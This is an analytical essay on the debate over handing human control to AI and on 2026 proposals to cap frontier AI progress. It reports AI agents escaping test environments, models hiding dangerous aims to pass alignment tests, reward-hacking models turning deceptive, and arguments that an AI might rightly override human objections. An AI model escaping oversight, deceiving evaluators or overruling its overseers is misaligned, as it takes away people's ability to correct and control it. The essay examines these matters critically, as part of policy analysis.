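### From inevitable to good

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable but could turn out well or badly, and he encourages people to think positively about it. But if it could go either way, people still have to decide when and how it should happen, even if they can't prevent it.

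Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would consider building one a triumph. He also sees succession as part of a cosmic sequence in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He calls people, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have a child without knowing how intelligence works. He expects that we will understand designed minds, which will let us, and later the minds themselves, improve them deliberately.

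This doesn't describe the AI that people are building. Anyone with the weights can copy a language model, and nobody understands how it works, so it is more like a replicator by Sutton's own definition. He could answer that the age of design has hardly begun, since he expects another kind of system to overtake language models, but then it is too early to be proud of that age.

Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that most people have no say over nuclear weapons and little influence on their governments anyway. Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. When Sutton suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring, Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Patel would settle for giving AI good values, as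 parents do with children whose careers they can't plan. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts.

Sutton did agree that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the change is inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he also opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. But without some central authority, people who refused could do little to stop a company that went ahead.

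### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, would welcome only a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has interviewed many scientists and philosophers about what would make a successor worthy. The title of one episode, *Martin Rees - If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sums up the view of the British astronomer and former president of the Royal Society.

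Faggella held a symposium on the subject for about 100 people from AI laboratories and intellectual circles. There he named two qualities that a successor should have, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* in Today's General Counsel. One is consciousness, meaning it has experiences. The other is autopoiesis, biologists' word for the way a living cell continually makes its own parts. Faggella applies it to a mind that keeps generating itself and can find new kinds of meaning and value.

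Whether AI is conscious matters a great deal if it replaces people, because machines that felt nothing could fill the galaxy with factories and laboratories and nobody would be there to enjoy any of it. Consciousness matters less if people only hand over control, since they could live well under an AI that felt nothing if it treated them well.

But being autopoietic or conscious doesn't make something fit to rule, since bacteria are autopoietic and tyrants such as Nero were conscious. A being with both qualities might have a life that is valuable in itself, but people would still need to know how it would treat everyone else. There is also no agreed test for consciousness. Language models learn from millions of descriptions of feelings, so a model could describe feelings whether or not it had any. Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher who spoke at the symposium, warned that people who build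 AI without understanding consciousness may produce something they can neither control nor trust.

Davis proposed that AI should pursue values beyond present human understanding, which she called "cosmic alignment". But if an AI announced that it had discovered a higher good that required it to ignore human objections, people would have no way to tell whether this was a moral discovery or a fault in its training.

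Faggella's standard gives little reason to support the present race, which he criticised at the symposium. Customers pay for useful systems that follow instructions. No company makes money from a model's inner life, and a model that kept changing its own values would be very hard to sell, so the race would produce a worthy successor only by luck.

A more cautious case treats a successor as insurance against extinction. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They think a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on might be useful if climate change or an incurable virus threatened to kill everyone anyway. This argument doesn't justify building a successor that might itself cause the extinction.

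### Torres on merging

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the attention to successionists hides a more popular idea. Torres says many people who reject successionists still want biological humans to give way to "posthumans", as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres attributes this view to a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and calls it the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley.

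The heads of two leading laboratories are among the examples. Sam Altman has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could digitise them later. Dario Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he added that they carry risks.

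Torres distinguishes creating posthumans from letting them replace everyone else. Some people want only to create them, and expect posthumans and biological people to live side by side. Torres finds this totally implausible, because biological people would be no use to the posthumans and would take up resources that the posthumans could use for something else.

The criticism usefully raises the question of who "we" are when someone says that we will survive by merging. People who couldn't afford the procedure, or didn't want it, might lose every important role just as surely as if machines had taken those roles. Extinction would also require posthumans who care more about resources than about people. A woman who had uploaded her mind might well care about a sister who hadn't, though her distant descendants might care less. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly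 that our species should die out. Torres calls this whole group "pro-extinctionist", but the label often describes where Torres thinks a view leads rather than what the person who holds it wants.

### Teslo's estimate

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November 2026, after living in San Francisco for three weeks. She reported that people there often described handover as one of the better outcomes. She wrote that it would make humanity the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction others decide. She could not see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity was supposed to agree to the handover.

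Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Parekh says Teslo had spent her first weeks in the city talking to people in and around the laboratories. Her figure is an informed impression, not a survey result, and people who like to discuss the end of human rule with a visiting writer are not a random sample. Even with a random sample of 50 people, all asked the same question, a result of 35 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

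The estimate also includes people with different attitudes. The laboratory employee she quotes at the start of her essay said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Some of the others welcomed rule by AI.

But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had noticed the view too. He calls it the "silent consensus" and told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, though people there disagree about whether it is good. Jan Leike of Anthropic denied that there is such a consensus, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ball and Leike work for rival companies, and by then each company had an interest in how the public saw the other.

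### Amodei's denial

On 25 November Mills reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her article collected earlier remarks by Amodei, the company's chief executive:

- In 2024 he said that AI systems might lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them.
- His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.
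- In February 2026 he said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake, and would need time to adapt.
- That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first.

Mills also reported him saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. She mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

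Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that greater efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that he said the argument against a human autocrat applies word for word to government by AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called such government a "terrible idea". Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover earlier that month.

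Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wanted limits on recursive self-improvement and repeated that it would be unsafe for Claude to build the next frontier model without real human oversight and understanding. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they talk about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

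Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh, for instance, lists the co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". Williams adds that handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence at the company. He cites Teslo's estimate as the share of the safety community that supports handover, which is a stronger claim than Teslo's "some version of it".

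Mowshowitz looked for contradictions and found that the denial matched Amodei's consistent public position. The closest thing to a counterexample was the 2023 slide, which Mowshowitz doubts ever got full corporate approval. Most of the remarks Mills collected are about particular kinds of work. The passage on the economy comes closest to being about government, because whoever decides what to reward has power over everyone, but Amodei offered it as one possibility. Amodei has been willing to imagine AI with a great deal of authority, but his record doesn't show him recommending AI rule, so the flat denial deserves more weight than an inference from these remarks.

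Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing tasks is harder to defend than his sincerity. Auditing a tax return, recommending bail, approving a drug and drafting a budget are all tasks, and a minister who had delegated all of them might have nothing left to do but sign. This would be gradual disempowerment, even if each step were sensible. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar, a world in which people can no longer understand finance, politics or science. To keep the distinction meaningful, Amodei would need a rule about which decisions people must be able to understand and take back.

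### A wiser ruler

Supporters of handover often begin with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars drive more safely than people, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI could prevent disasters better than any government, it would be irrational or even unethical to stop it from doing so.

The comparison works best where everyone agrees about the goal. Nearly everybody wants fewer road deaths, and anyone can count them. No similar count would settle how much to tax the rich or whether to allow abortion, because people disagree about what a good result would be. A town can also take its driverless cars off the road if it dislikes them.

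An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, addresses moral decisions. It accepts some of the worry about AIs taking over institutions and locking people out of power, but argues that the danger is the wrong kind of handoff and that people should aim for the right kind. A ruler that knew more than any person, never tired and had no relatives to enrich might well see injustices that we miss. People have often been confident and wrong about moral questions, such as slavery.

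Human rule is dangerous too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that people destroy civilisation, by nuclear war or in some other way. Over a century the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or 63 per cent. If an AI ruler would remove that danger, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the ruler itself turns out to be a disaster, handover looks like the safer choice.

But people can also wait. Over ten years they would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If research in those years cut the chance of a disastrous ruler from 20 to 5 per cent, the total risk would be

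1 − 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.14,

or 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for handing over at once. With these invented numbers, waiting is better as long as ten years of research would bring the chance of a bad ruler below about 11.5 per cent. A permanent handover is one decision that nobody can correct afterwards, so it pays to be slow about it.

Alexander would hand over control only to an AI that people were satisfied was fully aligned. In his most ambitious version, which he calls "God", people would then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. His proposal depends almost entirely on meeting that condition. Present tests cannot show that a model has no dangerous hidden aims, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to pass them. People could also mistakenly conclude that an AI was aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence.

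### Self-government and responsibility

The calculation above treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good, but some people would object to an AI ruler even if it were certain to be kind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a good human despot who saw everything. He objected that people with no say in their own affairs would stop developing their minds and their ability to act. An AI ruler might encourage people to hold debates and elections, but if it overruled them whenever something important was at stake, they would decide only minor matters.

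Some kinds of handover are more limited. Another of Alexander's five versions is called "Night Watchman", political philosophers' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI limited to that job would leave most of politics to people. They would still depend on it never to expand its role, and they couldn't stop it if it were much more powerful than they were.

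On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles for AI into practice.

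His warning about personhood is practical as well as moral, since a company could blame its AI for a death if the law treated the AI as a person. He and Amodei seem to disagree more about life-and-death decisions, at least going by what Amodei said in February. They could both accept a hospital in which AI reads the scans and a named doctor answers for the results. But a doctor who is responsible for a thousand diagnoses a day and can't check them is mainly there to take the blame, because human oversight has value only if the overseer has enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

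### What Americans think of it

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent US adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the answers:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
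| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These are Teslo's paraphrases, and the exact wording matters. An "AI-run future" and a "world run by superintelligent AI" sound much the same, but the results differ by eight points. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about two points, so the wording or the choice of answers probably explains the difference. Most people have also never had to think about an AI that governs well, and could change their minds if they saw one work. Even so, a clear majority opposed AI rule in every version of the question. Fewer people wanted to rule out superintelligent agents altogether, which suggests that some Americans object more to being governed by these machines than to their existence.

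If a few companies or officials handed over control against the wishes of most people, humanity would not have made that decision. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further, arguing that nobody voted to build AGI. He quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might contribute to the written principles that guide Claude, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. In September Amodei also said that he was open to some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely's objection is strong, and it applies equally to Amodei's rivals. If elected governments get involved only after the technology is built, they can regulate it but can no longer decide whether to build it.

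Competition may make it irrelevant whether people agree to hand over control. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that opposing a handoff is easy in principle, but that in practice the organisations that bet on AI have done best for decades. Whatever those organisations originally wanted, roon argued, they speed up AI's arrival and hand more of themselves over to it. AI could then govern by default even though nearly everyone, including most of the people building it, said they opposed that outcome.

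Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories have no workable alternative to handing over control. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested that aligned AIs could monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned system became strong enough to endanger the world. Barak admits the present approach will not achieve this, and Mowshowitz points out that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids handover and isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. OpenAI's leaders said on 30 November that they would rather not build it than surrender human control.

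## 2026: proposals to limit how far AI may exceed people

A laboratory's promise not to build superintelligence does little good if a rival builds it instead. In 2026, people inside the leading laboratories began asking for limits on every laboratory. This was a considerable change, since the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

### The July staff statement

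On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of that day's signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the text in *Import AI 467*. It runs roughly as follows:

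1. AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.
3. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time".
4. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to do so themselves. But they included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the people leading the AI race evidently believed that none of them could safely drop out on their own.

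### OpenAI's halt and Altman's speech

OpenAI twice paused training on its own, though not for long enough to leave the race. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It then improved its security, but another agent escaped on 20 September, and OpenAI announced a second pause five days later (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

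The halt covered training and testing of OpenAI's newest models, and any internal use of them with tools, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running. The company abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, planned a new one with more alignment work, and said it might have to pause again. Anthropic, which had similar incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and suspended non-essential training.

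Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the halt. The company decided when to stop and would decide when to resume, and its rivals had not promised to wait. OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost". The halt is good evidence that a leading laboratory will give up some time to fix a known fault. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Also in September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto them.

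By October, some people wanted to limit the intelligence of AI systems itself. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, raised the idea but gave few details. The conference rules kept him from naming them. Newton suggests that a limit could apply to a system's compute, the number of copies it may run, its use in AI research, or the models a company may release. He adds that nobody can yet enforce any of these limits.

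### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the idea more definite in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal would work like this:

1. The laboratories agree on a limit to how capable AI may become relative to people.
2. A laboratory that reaches the limit stops there until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough for the next stage.
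3. The limit can rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki had suggested a suitable milestone a week earlier. Developers would have to develop a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, which is becoming less reliable, before going further. A laboratory might, for example, have to show that its new monitor catches models deliberately trained to misbehave.

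This proposal improves on a six-month pause, which ends on a fixed date even if no one has learned anything by then. It is also much less strict than the 2025 call for a prohibition, because OpenAI still wants to build smarter AI and expects the limit to keep moving.

Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to inspect the laboratories or set a penalty for going over. In his commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair about the text, because a company can't break a limit that has no number, but too harsh about the principle, since a rule that a laboratory must prove its safeguards first could stop it for years. Letting the limit rise with human ability could also weaken it. If an engineer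 with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human, every better assistant would justify a higher limit.

Amodei published his own essay on the same day, asking for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Both promises specified lengths of time, so outsiders with access could check them, but they applied only to Anthropic.

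### How perplexity works

Any shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a story about a noisy pet continues "the dog barked loudly", and that two models gave each correct word these probabilities before seeing it:

| Next word | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| barked | 0.8 | 0.9 |
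| loudly | 0.1 | 0.3 |

To get the probability of the whole phrase, we multiply each column, which gives 0.01 for the older model and 0.081 for the newer one. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per word:

0.01^(−1/4) = 3.16 and 0.081^(−1/4) = 1.87.

The older model was about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among three words, and the newer one as someone choosing at random between two. (The models actually predict tokens, which are not always whole words.) Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the error score L in the scaling laws. Here L is 1.15 for the older model and 0.63 for the newer one.

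A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a word the model rated as likely takes fewer bits to store. The phrase would take about 6.6 bits with the older model and about 3.6 with the newer one.

### Why Pachocki chose it

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. In his view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves, so a drop in perplexity is a warning that such abilities may be coming, even if nobody has a test for them yet. This warning works no matter how much of the research AI does.

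Pachocki published OpenAI's scores to support his case for limits on AI, although competitors can use them to judge the company's progress. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to about 45 per cent. As the scores fell, models learned to converse fluently, then to hack at an expert level, then to produce results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where the correct token's typical probability would be about 50 per cent, but he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

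The score has a serious weakness as a basis for a safety limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable.

Perplexity also can't measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next token better than people did, so by that standard AI surpassed people years before it could do most of their work.

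### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve for loss, his word for the same score, and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

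It misses whatever a model learns after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

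A laboratory could also manipulate the score through the way it trains a model or formats the test. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that scores can mislead even without cheating, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90. If one company counts 100 tokens and the other 130, their scores are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window without being any better. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem.

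Kaplan's third objection is that limiting loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous because it can teach models to take shortcuts. An article on the Chinese news site Sina cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other situations. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

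Pachocki had already proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan agree more than their exchange makes it seem. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on a single number, and the evidence from o3 supports Kaplan.

### How much a limit would slow progress

A leaky limit could still be useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If this held at the frontier, where the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, a limit on perplexity would still allow

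14 × 0.52 = 7.3 points a year.

Ivanov isn't sure it would hold. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put much more effort into everything else, so progress might slow by less than half.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. They also note that a company could easily cheat such a limit by training a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z zero probability, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

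Another problem is that research would continue during the halt. Companies would accumulate better training methods that they were not allowed to use, and progress could jump when the limit rose or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that even a temporary halt gives people time, and that a weak standard can be improved later. They would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

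Governments or companies could instead limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work should count toward such a limit. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would give the company no reason to spend its remaining compute on safety. They therefore exempt safety research and some other work, and count doubtful cases as capability work because a company under pressure will relabel as much of its capability work as it can.

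### What governments have done

The European Commission has legal powers that the laboratories' proposals lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic formally over their escaped agents. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a laboratory could exceed a limit with a model it used only internally, and recursive self-improvement would happen through internal use.

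Britain has proposed a compact for the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the European Union. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so members would have to write the compact into their own laws before anyone could enforce it.

According to Newton, the US government opposes such limits and has wavered between something close to a licensing system for frontier models and urging American companies to go faster. In the autumn, AI leaders signed a White House accord with President Trump. Altman says they agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Newton quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Some American states have gone further with laws on frontier AI. In September, the sponsors of three such laws called the behaviour of escaped agents "alarming" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors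 of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay gives some support to Tegmark's view that the party has its own reasons to restrain Chinese companies. But a country can set safety standards and still build AI as fast as possible, and China has not offered to stop at any particular level.

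### Whether limits protect the leaders

The Huxiu essay that criticised Pachocki in September treats his call for a slowdown as an "asymmetric brake", because when everyone slows down, the leader keeps its place and the others never catch up. The essay argues that international coordination becomes a barrier to entry, and that whoever writes the safety standards or certifies the auditors gains power over everyone else. It compares this with Western export controls on semiconductors.

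The objection is stronger against a speed limit than against a ceiling. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead. If everyone works at half speed, its nearest rival needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader instead has to stop at a ceiling for a year, the rival can catch up in four months. OpenAI's proposal would set the leaders back most while the ceiling holds. They could regain their lead when the ceiling rises if they had spent the year collecting better methods. They would also have an advantage if they wrote the tests, which is a good reason to have people from several countries write them.

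### Cheating and commercial pressure

The Huxiu essay also criticises closed laboratories because outsiders cannot check what they say about their systems. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. This could answer much of the criticism of those two companies. However, Chinese and American laboratories are unlikely to admit evaluators from each other's countries.

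Inspection alone would not be enough. In the earlier race example, the weaker team got 0.5 if it kept its promise to take every precaution and 0.79 if it cheated and won. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching it, and simply make it stop. It then gets 0.5, the same as if it had been honest, so on average cheating is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.645.

The team still does better by cheating, because it loses nothing if caught. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 0.29, which is more than half of what the team gets by complying. The lack of a penalty in OpenAI's proposal is therefore as serious a gap as the lack of an inspector.

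Commercial pressure may lead even honest companies to abandon a limit. Altman said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do, but he and Brockman now argue that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind. OpenAI's halts show that companies sometimes accept that disadvantage, but those halts dealt with faults in test environments, which engineers could find and repair. A limit that lasts until somebody invents a better way to monitor AI could last for years, and no company has shown that it would wait that long while a rival kept going.

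### What would count as coordination

A numerical limit would be better evidence than separate pauses that uncoordinated development had ended, provided every company able to reach the limit, including the Chinese ones, accepted it before any of them got there. Separate pauses would not show this, even if several companies happened to pause in the same month. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and the right to publish their findings without a company's permission. Somebody outside the industry would need the power to impose a penalty.

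Companies' behavior at the limit would be more convincing than anything they signed. A laboratory would have to reach the limit while able to build a better model, fail to show that its safeguards were good enough, and wait while its rivals also waited. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. If every leading laboratory did so, outsiders could see whether chips had moved from training to other work. As of 5 December 2026, the laboratories had not agreed on a number for the limit, so none had yet had to decide whether to wait.
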